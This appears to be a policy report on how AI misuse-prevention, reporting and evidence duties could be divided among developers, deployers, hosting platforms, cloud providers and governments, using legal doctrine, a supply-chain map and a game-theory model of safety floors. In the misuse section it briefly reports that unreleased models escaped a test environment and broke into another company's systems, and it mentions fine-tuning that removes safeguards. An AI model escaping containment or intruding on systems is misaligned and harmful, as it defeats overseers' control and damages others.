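# Dividing AI safety duties among developers, deployers, hosts and governments when evidence about them is uneven

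## Who takes part in supplying AI, and what safety duties can each be given?

Several organisations usually help to supply an artificial intelligence (AI) system. One company trains a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Other companies adapt the model, store it, rent out the computers it runs on, and build the chatbots and image generators that people use. Researchers call this network the AI supply chain. When someone uses AI to write fraudulent letters or to make sexual images of a child, several of these organisations may have had a chance to make that harder or to tell the authorities. Lawmakers have to decide which of them must do so, although researchers know a good deal about some of them and very little about others.

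A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a model and decides how to release it. A modifier changes someone else's model, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. A deployer puts a model to use in a product or service. Hosts store or run models and services for others. They include model hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, where people upload and download models, and cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out computers for training and running models. The user is at the end of this supply chain. Governments are outside it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) treats regulators as external bodies that can study the chain or intervene in it but have so far done little to shape it.

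Developer, deployer and host are roles, and one company can hold several. Google, for example, rents out computers, trains models and sells an assistant built on them. For this reason, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) recommends that lawmakers regulate by role, not by type of company. Sources also define the roles differently. Under the European Union's AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer" is whoever uses the system under its own authority. A bank that buys a fraud-detection tool is therefore a deployer in EU law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the same bank a user and keeps "deployer" for the firms between developer and user that adapt the model.

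What each party can do depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) advises policymakers to start with the release method.

### A closed model, reached through its developer's service

Suppose a developer trains a language model on rented computers and keeps it there. A small software firm builds a letter-writing app that uses the model, but the firm never receives a copy. The app sends each user's text to the developer's service through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on computers the developer controls, and the service sends its answer back to the app. One user of the app writes letters to defraud pensioners.

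The developer has the most ways to control how a model is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring usage, capping the number of requests, looking for anomalous activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The developer can keep this control even after fine-tuning, because a customer who tailors a model with the developer's own tools leaves the changed copy on the developer's servers. But the developer lacks context. It may see a well-written letter about a pension without knowing who will receive it. It also cannot undo an answer already delivered, so a fraudster whose account is closed keeps any letters the model has already written.

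The deployer, here the software firm, knows what the app is for and who has signed up. It can require identification, ban certain uses, filter outputs and rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every user's text. But it cannot inspect or repair the model, and it often knows little about how the developer trained and tested it. If it finds a fault in the model itself, it can only complain to the developer or change supplier. It also cannot recall a letter that has already been delivered to a pensioner.

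The cloud provider supplies the developer's computing power and bills by use, so it already measures computing operations, processor hours and energy. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that it can also cut a customer off at once, much as a bank freezes an account. But billing records show only how much computing a customer bought, not what any single request contained, and closer tracking could expose the customer's trade secrets. Cutting off the developer to stop one fraudster would also cut off every honest user of the model.

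A model hosting platform has no role on this route because there is no file to share. Only the user knows what the letters are for. The user can stop at any time but cannot get a sent letter back. The government sees what companies publish or what the law makes them disclose. It can change the rules for everybody and punish offenders it can identify within its jurisdiction, but many fraudsters are unidentified or outside it.

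### An open-weight model, downloaded and changed

Now suppose the developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. *MAIAM* opposes open release for the most capable systems, but grants that publishing weights lets people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages and audit them independently. Someone downloads the model, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests and uploads the result to a hosting platform. The letter-writing firm then runs that version on computers rented from a cloud provider.

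The developer of an open-weight model has full control of it until release and almost none afterwards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the model's use can no longer be observed from a central point, and the release cannot be retracted. The developer can publish a safer version, but old copies keep working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says, for example, that OpenAI could patch or withdraw a closed model but could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

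Developers who release a model's weights can still learn about some misuse indirectly. The *Framework* suggests that they watch for abuse of comparable closed systems, examine modified versions that appear in public, and share early warnings. They can also embed a watermark in what the model generates, or a fingerprint that links derivatives to their source, though both are harder to maintain once other people hold the weights. Developers can learn from such signals that a kind of misuse exists, but will rarely be able to trace the person writing to pensioners.

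The modifier can do almost anything with its copy of the model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, including removing safety mechanisms, merging it with other models, compressing it to run on cheaper machines and connecting it to tools. Modifiers have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, and that the concern is the highly motivated few. But if one of those few uploads a modified model, others can use it without doing the work themselves, and the modifier, like the developer, cannot recall the copies.

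The hosting platform sees the file, its description, the uploading account and the number of downloads. It can refuse the upload or take the page down later. It does not see what people do with the model on their own computers, and taking the page down does not delete copies already downloaded.

The deployer's position changes most, because the software firm now runs the model itself. It can keep logs, limit requests, install filters and swap the model for another. Many of the controls the developer had on the closed route now belong to a firm that may have four employees and no safety staff. The cloud provider can still meter usage and cut off service, and here a cutoff would stop one app instead of a developer's whole service. But metering doesn't necessarily reveal which model is running, and a customer who loses one provider can look for another. A fraudster with a good enough computer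 can run the model on it, filling the roles of both deployer and cloud provider. The government is then left with an offender to find and a chain of modifiers and platforms that may run through several countries.

### The accountability horizon

On both routes, each party generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties those deal with in turn. Farther out, it may not know who is involved or where the data goes. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) named the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see the "accountability horizon". Its distance varies with the actor and the chain, and the chain may change from one use to the next.

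Several organisations can each add instructions to the same request through system prompts before it reaches the model. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation sees only the text it added itself. The answer may therefore depend on a combination of instructions that none of them wrote or tested.

Safety duties are hard to assign in many AI supply chains because judging a risk properly requires knowing both how the model was made and what people use it for, and nobody in the chain knows both. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, give several reasons why this knowledge isn't passed along: companies keep it confidential, a company may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk comes from two components interacting and appears only when the finished system is in use. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that risk management, on which much AI legislation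 relies, suits such chains at all.

That seems too strong for some kinds of misuse. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever the context, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, so a developer that sees a request for it on its own service can recognise the problem without knowing the deployer's business. Knowledge of that business matters far more for the letter to a pensioner, which might be fraud or a reminder from the pension fund.

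How far a company can see along the AI supply chain depends partly on its own business decisions. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI service providers write contracts that reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming responsibility for what customers do with it. In 2023 they found few if any checks on who those customers were. Checking identities and monitoring for misuse would let providers see further, if only by a step or two. A law can also make a company answerable for things it cannot see. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act under which a customer that put an AI service to an unintended purpose could become responsible for how someone else had trained and tested the model, with no means of complying.

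### Who depends on whom

Earlier maps of AI supply chains mostly covered one platform, one family of models or one point in time. In November 2026, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues published a much broader one, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 providers of large models and searched Google for news of their partnerships, investments, licences and similar deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They collected over 13,000 documents and ran a language model over each one twice to extract relationships between two parties, such as who supplied chips to whom. After merging duplicate names and dropping rarely mentioned organisations, they had 4,520 actors joined by 37,472 links. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. Of these, 45 were right on every point, one described an established deal as proposed, and four had sources that could no longer be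 checked.

Among companies in the network, the best-connected tenth held 80% of all relationships. The figure was about 86% for chips and computing, 85% for models and 71% for data. This concentration dipped during 2023 but has risen over the whole period, even though the number of companies has grown. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections. They also link clusters of companies that otherwise deal mostly among themselves, so trouble at one of them could spread widely. Hugging Face is smaller, but 942 organisations lie within two steps downstream of it, counting only relationships in which one party supplies another.

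An AI model's users can quickly end up several steps removed from its developer. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, licensed access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft. Anyone using a ByteDance product built on that access would be three steps from OpenAI, which is further than a developer can usually see along its supply chain.

The map has gaps, most of which Cen and colleagues acknowledge. Coverage is densest around the 36 companies they started with, the documents are mainly in English, and private deals are missing. About 80% of the links each rest on a single document. The percentages count relationships regardless of size, so a trial subscription can count as much as a billion-dollar contract. The team expects figures based on revenue to show even more concentration. The analysis also leaves out individuals, which matters for questions of misuse because a pseudonymous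 modifier who strips a model of its safeguards does not appear. A legislator can use the map to estimate how many organisations a duty on Microsoft or Hugging Face would affect, but a company's many links are not evidence that it is a channel for misuse.

### Misuse and three kinds of duty

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, but a system can also cause the same kind of damage without anyone intending it. According to press reports that Cen and colleagues gathered, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment on their own in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If a criminal had aimed the same models at the same target, that would have been misuse, and it would have raised questions that the real case did not: who the customer was, whether anyone had noticed earlier attempts, and whether somebody could have closed the account. The EU AI Act's definition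 of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a person who makes a fake sexual image of a former partner out of spite misuses AI but is not a deployer under the Act.

Three kinds of duty might address misuse. A prevention duty requires an actor to take steps to make misuse harder or less harmful, such as testing a model before release or checking who a customer is. A reporting duty requires an actor to tell a regulator, the police or another body about an event, a user or some material. An evidence duty requires an actor to keep, measure or disclose information about its own part in misuse. For example, a hosting platform might have to count the complaints it receives about models stripped of their safeguards and publish how it responded to those complaints.

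The law sets all of these duties in advance. Even a duty to report incidents exists before any incident happens, and a company can break it by staying silent. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, lets the state's Attorney General sue a developer for up to $1 million for failing to report a safety incident.

Liability applies after someone has been harmed, when a court decides who must pay. Hopkins and colleagues call this reparation, and distinguish it from prevention, recourse (stopping the harm) and repair (correcting it). Liability can also help prevent harm, since a company that fears a lawsuit may take precautions nobody ordered. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers initially pay to comply with rules set in advance and usually pass the expense on to customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss first and must then seek compensation, which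 may be slow and uncertain. A defrauded pensioner would find this hard, particularly if she had to pursue a chain of companies she had never heard of.

### Evidence about an actor and evidence about a chain

Suppose the police seize a thousand of the fraudulent letters and establish that a language model wrote them. They now have chain-level evidence, meaning they know that misuse happened somewhere in the supply chain but not yet through whom. Actor-level evidence is about a particular organisation, or a well-defined class such as platforms that accept anonymous uploads. It consists of answers to four questions.

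1. Did the misuse pass through this actor?
2. Did the actor know of it, or could it have known?
3. Could it have acted?
4. Would acting have reduced the harm?

On the closed route, the developer's logs might show whether the letters passed through its service. The developer could have known about the fraud only if the letters looked suspicious enough without their context. It could certainly have closed the account, but whether that would have protected anyone depends on how easily the fraudster could have moved to another service, which can't be determined from logs.

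The answers are quite different for the same developer if it releases the model's weights openly. The fraudster used those weights, but the developer never received a request, and by the time anyone wrote a letter it could do nothing. Any case for giving the developer a duty has to rest on what it knew and could have done before release. The platform may have distributed the modified version with a description that advertised the missing safeguards. Such a description would be evidence that the platform could have known about the modification, though hardly about the pensioners. Taking the page down would have helped only if few copies were already in circulation.

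Records of real incidents often give much less detail than this. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of reported AI incidents, classes the party in each position as named, described (for instance "a US regional bank") or unknown. Unknown includes cases where the reports mention only "scammers" or nobody. An incident with every position unknown provides only chain-level evidence. If the deployer is named, that helps establish which party the misuse passed through, but not what that deployer knew or could have done.

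Clear answers to all four questions would not by themselves create a duty. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminology paper on AI systems that act against their instructions, argues similarly that a victim's ability to reduce the harm shows where prevention was feasible, but that any obligation needs separate grounds, such as proportionality and resources. The wording of the second question also matters, because if only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by keeping no logs and asking its customers nothing.

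## On what grounds can duties be divided, and how does one actor's duty change what the others do?

A lawmaker who gives a duty to one organisation in the AI supply chain and not to another needs a reason. Legal writers usually look at what the organisation controls, what it could have predicted and what it gains. Economists compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Either approach can go wrong when applied to one organisation at a time, because a duty on one changes how useful the others' precautions are and may change how much the others do.

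### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, finds four principles in EU law and the wider literature on regulating risk: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

The more an organisation controls the design or operation of a system, the more it should do to prevent harm, just as a manufacturer is responsible for a product it designed. A developer picks the training data and builds in safeguards. A deployer decides who may use the system and whether a person checks the results. Teichmann accepts that publishing a model's weights should lighten some of the developer's duties, because the developer can no longer control what people do with them. That is reasonable for a duty to monitor use, which the developer couldn't perform anyway. Loss of control is a much weaker reason to relax duties that apply before release.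 The developer had full control until then and chose to give it up, and relaxing those duties would reward companies for making their models impossible to recall.

Organisations should also guard against the harms they can reasonably foresee. Developers can foresee general dangers, such as a language model helping somebody write malware. Deployers can foresee the dangers of a particular use, so a company that screens job applicants with AI should check whether the system discriminates. This duty doesn't cover harms an organisation couldn't reasonably foresee. The developer of a general model knows that some users will write fraudulent letters, but not that a particular app will attract people who target pensioners.

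Under the benefit principle, which resembles "the polluter pays", whoever profits from AI should bear some of the cost of its harms. On Teichmann's view, a bank that saves money by automating credit scoring should spend part of the saving on checking the results. Teichmann also cites the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive as an expression of this idea, although the European Commission has withdrawn the proposal (Mozilla, 2025). Benefit seems a better guide to who should pay than to who should act. NVIDIA earns a great deal from AI chips but can do almost nothing about a letter to a pensioner, while a volunteer who runs a small hosting platform may earn nothing and still be able to take down a page. A lawmaker could separate paying from acting by charging a levy on the companies that profit and spending it on checks by others.

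Capability covers both skill and resources. Developers have the researchers and computers to probe a model for flaws, and a hospital has the patients and doctors to find out whether a diagnostic tool works on its wards. Teichmann would not expect a small company that fine-tunes an open model to fix an inherited flaw by retraining the whole model. The company might instead have to document the model's limits and test it for the narrow use it plans.

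Companies can influence how strongly several of these grounds apply to them. A company that barely tests its products will foresee fewer dangers than one that tests them thoroughly, and a company without a safety team is less capable than one that hired a team. If duties depended only on what each company actually foresees and can do, they would fall hardest on careful companies. Courts have long addressed this problem for foreseeability by asking what a reasonable company in the same position would have foreseen. Lawmakers could treat capability the same way by asking what safety staff a company of that size ought to have.

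The grounds can also conflict, as when someone retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests. The modifier controlled the change and could foresee its effects, but may be an anonymous hobbyist with no money. The developer has the experts and could foresee that somebody would do this, but lost control of the model once it was released. The hosting platform may earn almost nothing from the file, but it can take down the page. Teichmann expects the four principles together to keep any actor from being overburdened or escaping responsibility, but doesn't rank them for cases like this one. For grey areas, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and who can fix it. That test omits benefit and foreseeability, the two grounds that might justify giving the developer a duty.

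### Duties that fit the company's role

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a policy paper from the software trade association BSA, makes the industry's case for dividing duties by role. It sorts companies into developers, integrators and deployers. An integrator builds someone else's model into an application. A deployer, in BSA's usage, is the business that uses the finished tool, such as a bank deciding on loans.

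BSA argues for dividing duties mainly on the ground that each company knows its own part of the chain best. The deployer knows the facts of the particular use and often deals with consumers directly, so BSA considers it best positioned to judge whether the tool works as intended, review its outputs and decide how people should oversee it. If the law ignored these differences, companies would have to answer for things outside their control, and the company best able to protect consumers might have no duty to do so. BSA cites privacy law as a precedent. Many countries' privacy laws distinguish the controller, who decides how and why to process personal data, from the processor, who handles it on the controller's instructions.

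BSA represents companies that sell software, and they benefit from this division because it places the duties attached to a use on their customers, the businesses that use the tool. The argument could still be right, and much of it agrees with what Cobbe, Veale and Singh found about how little each company can see along the chain. But BSA has ordinary business use in mind, where a bank wants its loan tool to work properly and wants to know if it doesn't. BSA doesn't discuss hosts, and its argument applies poorly to misuse, because a fraudster knows best what a fraudulent letter is for but won't carry out any checks.

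Companies also partly define their own roles. The developer of a closed model may lack information about how customers use it partly because it has decided not to look, or has promised in its contracts not to. Such a promise may have good reasons, such as protecting the privacy of a hospital's patients. But if the law accepted a company's own description of its role, the company could choose its duties by choosing its business model. Lawmakers could avoid this by asking what a company in that position is able to find out, and at what cost and loss of privacy, whether or not it does so now.

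### What the supplier of a component owes

Courts have long dealt with a version of this problem in cases about companies that make parts. The usual rule in the United States, which the American Law Institute restated in 1998, makes the supplier of a component liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. A company that only sold a sound part isn't liable for what the buyer made with it, because otherwise a maker of switches would have to second-guess the design of every machine that contains one.

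For AI, this suggests that a developer selling the same non-defective model to thousands of firms through an API would bear little responsibility for what any one of them built, but would bear more if its engineers helped a customer tune the model and design the product. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the same doctrine to list factors that courts should weigh: the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient, the context of use, whether the supplier should have foreseen that use and its risks, and how far each party took part in what caused the harm. Most of these factors overlap with Teichmann's principles, although the list omits profit. Participation is a useful addition because a court can establish what a company did without relying on what it calls itself.

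In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the app. The court had to consider what a company further up the chain might owe even without misuse, since nobody had set out to harm him with the chatbot. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it had no role in the death, as Law360 reported in *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

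In May 2025 the judge allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a summary on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations that were sufficient. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the judge also declined to rule out that Google could be liable for aiding Character.AI's alleged misconduct. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling established only which facts would matter if Garcia could prove them.

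Google had also given the company access to its cloud computers. The order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, mentions this just before describing Google's alleged part as a "considerable level of involvement". But Google also had engineering and licensing ties to the company, so the ruling gives little guidance on what a cloud provider owes when it only rents out computers.

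The comparison with switches and other parts has limits. Struckman and Silbey (2025) point out that an AI supply chain differs from a traditional one partly because its steps contribute data and layers of inference. A customer who fine-tunes a model changes the model itself and can make a sound one unsafe, whereas a switch stays the same when it is installed in a machine. It is also hard to say what makes a general model defective, because the writing ability that most buyers want also lets the model produce a convincing fake letter from a pension fund.

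In EU law, it is also unclear whether an AI model is a component at all. The EU's new product liability rules can treat software either as a product itself or as part of another product, and the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* treats this distinction as important. AI companies might argue that they owe no compensation for a model's harmful output because it is information. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* explains that the EU court ruling behind that argument concerned a newspaper, and that a model may be closer to the traffic data a navigation system needs to function.

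### The lowest cost of avoiding harm

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different starting point in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It should therefore place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong and did not profit. If a hosting platform could prevent a fraud for €5 and the developer could prevent it for €500, the duty would go to the platform, even if the developer was richer and more careless.

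Calabresi also argued that when nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily pay somebody else to take the precaution. A deployer already has a contract with the developer and could buy a better filter, whereas the pensioner has no contract with anyone in the chain.

Courts apply a related test when they decide whether somebody was negligent. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Workers for other companies had handled the mooring lines, but the court held the barge's owner partly responsible too. Judge Learned Hand explained when someone owes a precaution with a short formula:

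B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If there is a 10% chance of a fraud that would cost pensioners €1,000, the expected harm is €100, and under the formula an actor must take any precaution that would prevent the fraud for less than €100. Most precautions only make harm less likely or less severe, so their burden should be compared with the reduction in expected harm.

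On a simple reading, Calabresi's rule selects one party. The Hand formula can apply to each party separately, and several may fail it at once. Neither determines which set of duties a lawmaker should impose on a whole chain of actors.

### Eight combinations of three duties

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fraudulent letters written with an open-weight model cause an expected harm of 100. Before release, the developer could train the model more thoroughly to refuse such requests, which would cost 20 and cut the harm by 50%. The hosting platform could screen uploads for versions without safeguards, which would cost 5 and cut the harm by 20%. The letter-writing firm that deploys the model could check who its customers are, which would cost 10 and cut the harm by 60%. Each percentage applies to whatever harm the other measures leave, so if only the host and the deployer act, the remaining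 harm is 100 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 32.

| Who takes the measure | Cost of measures | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Host | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Developer | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Developer and host | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| All three | 35 | 16 | 51 |
| Deployer | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Developer and deployer | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Deployer and host | 15 | 32 | **47** |

Each measure easily passes the Hand formula if the other two are absent. The developer's costs 20 and prevents 50, the host's costs 5 and prevents 20, and the deployer's costs 10 and prevents 60. But if a lawmaker imposed all three, the cost of the measures plus the remaining harm would total 51, which is worse than under a duty on the deployer alone. Once the deployer and the host act, only 32 of harm remains, so the developer would spend 20 to prevent 16.

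A lawmaker who looked for the single best-placed actor would do slightly better, but would leave out the host. The host's measure is the weakest of the three, and on its own it leaves the highest total. It is still worth adding to the deployer's measure, because it costs 5 and prevents another 8. If the developer also acts, the host's measure prevents only 4 and is no longer worth adding.

The order in which duties become law can matter too. A legislature that first imposed a duty on the developer would cut the total to 70, and adding one on the deployer would cut it to 50. Adding one on the host would then raise the total, so the legislature would stop at two duties. It could reach 47 only by repealing the developer's duty, and legislatures rarely repeal a duty that seems to be working.

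The answer is also quite sensitive to the expected harm. If that were above 125 instead of 100, all three duties together would be best. The answer also depends on the assumption that the measures' effects multiply. If the host's screening stopped only fraudsters whom the deployer would have caught anyway, the two measures together would leave harm of 40 and cost 15, for a total of 55, and the deployer should act alone. Nobody knows these figures for real measures with anywhere near this precision.

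Adding up costs and harm also hides who bears them. In the combination with the lowest total, two companies spend 15 and the pensioners still lose 32. With all three duties, the companies would spend another 20 and the pensioners would lose half as much. Someone who thinks a fraud victim's euro should count for more than a company's might reasonably prefer all three duties, and the benefit principle would also support them if the developer was profiting from the model.

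So far, no actor has reacted to what another does. Suppose instead that the developer already takes its measure voluntarily, which keeps the harm at 50, and a new law then requires the host to screen uploads. If the developer decides that safety is now the host's job and drops its measure, the harm rises to 80.

### How a duty on one firm can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to study when a firm would profit from reacting like this. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

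Their game has two firms. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for one field, such as medicine or law, and sells the result. The technology's performance and safety are each expressed as a number that starts at zero. The game runs in four steps.

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The developer raises performance and safety to levels of its choice, or stays out.
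3. The specialist raises them further, leaves them as they are, or stays out.
4. The product earns revenue, and the firms share it in a fixed proportion. If either has stayed out, both get nothing.

Revenue rises with the final performance and the final safety, so customers pay for both. Costs are quadratic, which means that going twice as far costs four times as much. Each firm pays only for its own part of the climb. Write α for performance and β for safety, with the subscript 0 for the level the developer reaches and 1 for the final level. In the simplest version the firms split the revenue equally, and their profits are:

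Developer: ½(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

Specialist: ½(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

Solving such a game starts with the last move, which is the specialist's. A specialist that adds an amount x of safety receives ½x in revenue and pays x², so its profit is highest when x is 0.25. The developer knows that the specialist will add 0.25 regardless of how much safety the developer provides, makes the same calculation and also chooses 0.25. Without regulation, final safety is therefore 0.5. Performance works the same way and earns each firm the same amount in all the cases below, so it can be left out.

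Now suppose the regulator makes the specialist alone responsible for bringing safety to at least 0.4, a level the product already exceeds. If the developer then contributes no safety, the specialist must supply the whole 0.4 to stay in business. The developer's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves its cost of 0.0625, so its profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. The specialist does 0.15 more than before and the developer does 0.25 less, so the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

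The specialist would prefer the old arrangement, but the developer chooses first. Without the floor, the developer could not have supplied a model with no safety, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the developer would have lost too much revenue. The floor guarantees that the specialist will make up the difference.

The table gives the results for several floors in this version of the game.

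| Safety floor | Safety after the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6, specialist only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.3, developer only | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

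A floor of 0.6 on the specialist alone does raise safety, because it is higher than the level the firms would have reached without regulation. The specialist pays for all of it and loses money on safety, but stays in the market because it still earns from performance. Laufer and colleagues find that a floor backfires only when it is weak, meaning at or below the unregulated level. A floor on the developer alone never backfires, because the developer moves first and has nobody to leave the work to.

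The last row is more surprising because safety doubles and both firms earn more, even though the law has only taken options away from them. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so each does too little. Together they would do best if each contributed 0.5. They could promise to do so, but once the developer had delivered its share, the specialist would earn more by contributing 0.25 than by contributing the promised 0.5 (0.3125 against 0.25). The developer would then earn 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal. It can foresee this, so it doesn't contribute 0.5 in the first place. Floors on both firms solve this problem by making the promise binding.

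Floors for both firms are not enough, however. With floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.4 for the specialist, the developer would contribute exactly 0.1, and safety would again be 0.4.

These results don't depend on the particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, some floor on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. Their result for floors that benefit both firms also requires that safety work not make performance work very much cheaper. They also let the firms negotiate how to share the revenue after learning the rules. They solved 49,686 games and tried three standard ways of settling the negotiation, and each still produced cases of backfiring.

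The firms in those negotiations could bargain only over percentages. A contract that also specified a level of safety might achieve much of what the floors achieve, without regulation. The paper notes that other kinds of contract might perform differently and leaves them to later work. Firms could rely on such contracts only if they could check each other's safety work, and a regulator would need the same ability.

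Laufer gives a plainer comparison in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article for a general audience. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and their suppliers had no duties, the suppliers might relax their quality controls. Laufer concludes that debates about which single actor is best positioned to prevent harm "miss the point". This directly challenges the reasoning in BSA's paper, but not its conclusion that different companies should have different duties.

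### Does the model apply to misuse?

In the game, customers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible for a hospital buying software that summarises doctors' notes. With misuse, the people who need protection are often not the customers. For example, a fraudster who buys a letter-writing app to deceive pensioners would rather it had fewer safeguards.

If customers paid nothing for safety, and safety work didn't make performance cheaper, the firms would provide no safety without regulation. A floor on the specialist could then only raise safety, so it could not backfire, as Laufer and colleagues note. But floors on both firms would no longer benefit both, since they would add costs without bringing in revenue. Both the risk of backfiring and the benefit to both firms therefore depend on a market that already rewards safety to some extent. Developers do spend money on preventing misuse,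 partly because they fear scandals and lawsuits. The model applies to the extent that these fears influence developers as revenue would, and a weak duty on deployers could reduce a developer's safety effort only if the developer would otherwise make some.

Nobody in the game is trying to cause harm. A real fraudster can look for the least protected product, so the lowest level of safety may matter more than the average. The specialist in the game also can only add safety, never remove it. Laufer and colleagues mention in a footnote that fine-tuning can erode safety, particularly when the weights are open, and leave this for further research. This erosion is a central problem for the misuse of open-weight models, because a modifier who trains away a model's refusals undoes safety work that the developer's floor required.

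In Laufer's model, the regulator and the firms also know exactly how safe the technology is at each stage, and a single number measures that safety, so one unit from the specialist is as good as one from the developer. Yet Laufer's article says that a company building medical software cannot easily identify the weaknesses it inherits from the underlying AI model. Where the specialist can't replace the developer's safety work, the developer has less room to withdraw it, because a specialist that couldn't meet the safety floor would leave the market and the developer would lose the revenue. A floor should therefore be most likely to backfire for measures that either firm could take, such as filtering outputs, and least likely for those that only the developer can take, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

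Most of the analysis covers one developer and one specialist, and none of it includes hosts. Laufer and colleagues leave competition to future work, but it could have the opposite effect. A specialist facing a floor would look for the model that made compliance cheapest, so developers might compete to offer safer models. That pressure would be weaker if only a few developers could supply a good enough model. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues found concentration in the supply chain they mapped, which gives some reason for concern, although five large developers can still compete fiercely.

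Finally, the model contains no data. Its costs, revenue shares and prices for safety are illustrative, and Laufer writes that it is not a measure of any existing law. The theorems establish that some floors backfire, but not how many do or how much safety is lost. In the simple version above, the specialist's floor backfires only between 0.375, where the developer withdraws its effort, and 0.5, above which the floor raises safety. Within that range, safety falls by at most a quarter of its original level. To know whether a proposed duty on deployers would backfire, a legislator would have to find out how much developers already do, why they do it, and whether they would stop.

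## How much is known about each actor's part in misuse?

To set duties well, a legislator needs to know what each organisation in the chain contributes to misuse and what it already does about it. The published evidence comes mainly from journalists, the companies themselves, outside reviewers whom companies have let in, and reports that companies send to the authorities. These sources cover some organisations far better than others. The coverage is often best for companies that search hardest for misuse and publish what they find, so a careful company can look like the worst offender.

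### Incident databases

Three public databases collect cases in which AI has caused harm, mostly from news coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* combined all three in September 2026 and, after merging duplicates, had 9,001 incidents going back to 2016.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each incident's record and the linked articles. Its task was to identify the deployer and the provider, as the EU AI Act defines them, and the upstream provider, which supplied the part through which the harm occurred, such as a model inside another company's app. It had to quote the words that supported each answer, and to answer "unknown" if it found none, even where general knowledge suggested a name. "Unknown" therefore means only that the actor wasn't named in these sources, and police with a court order might still identify it easily.

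A second, smaller model repeated a tenth of the coding as a check. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Over three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. Apparently it is harder to tell from a news story who was using a system than who made it.

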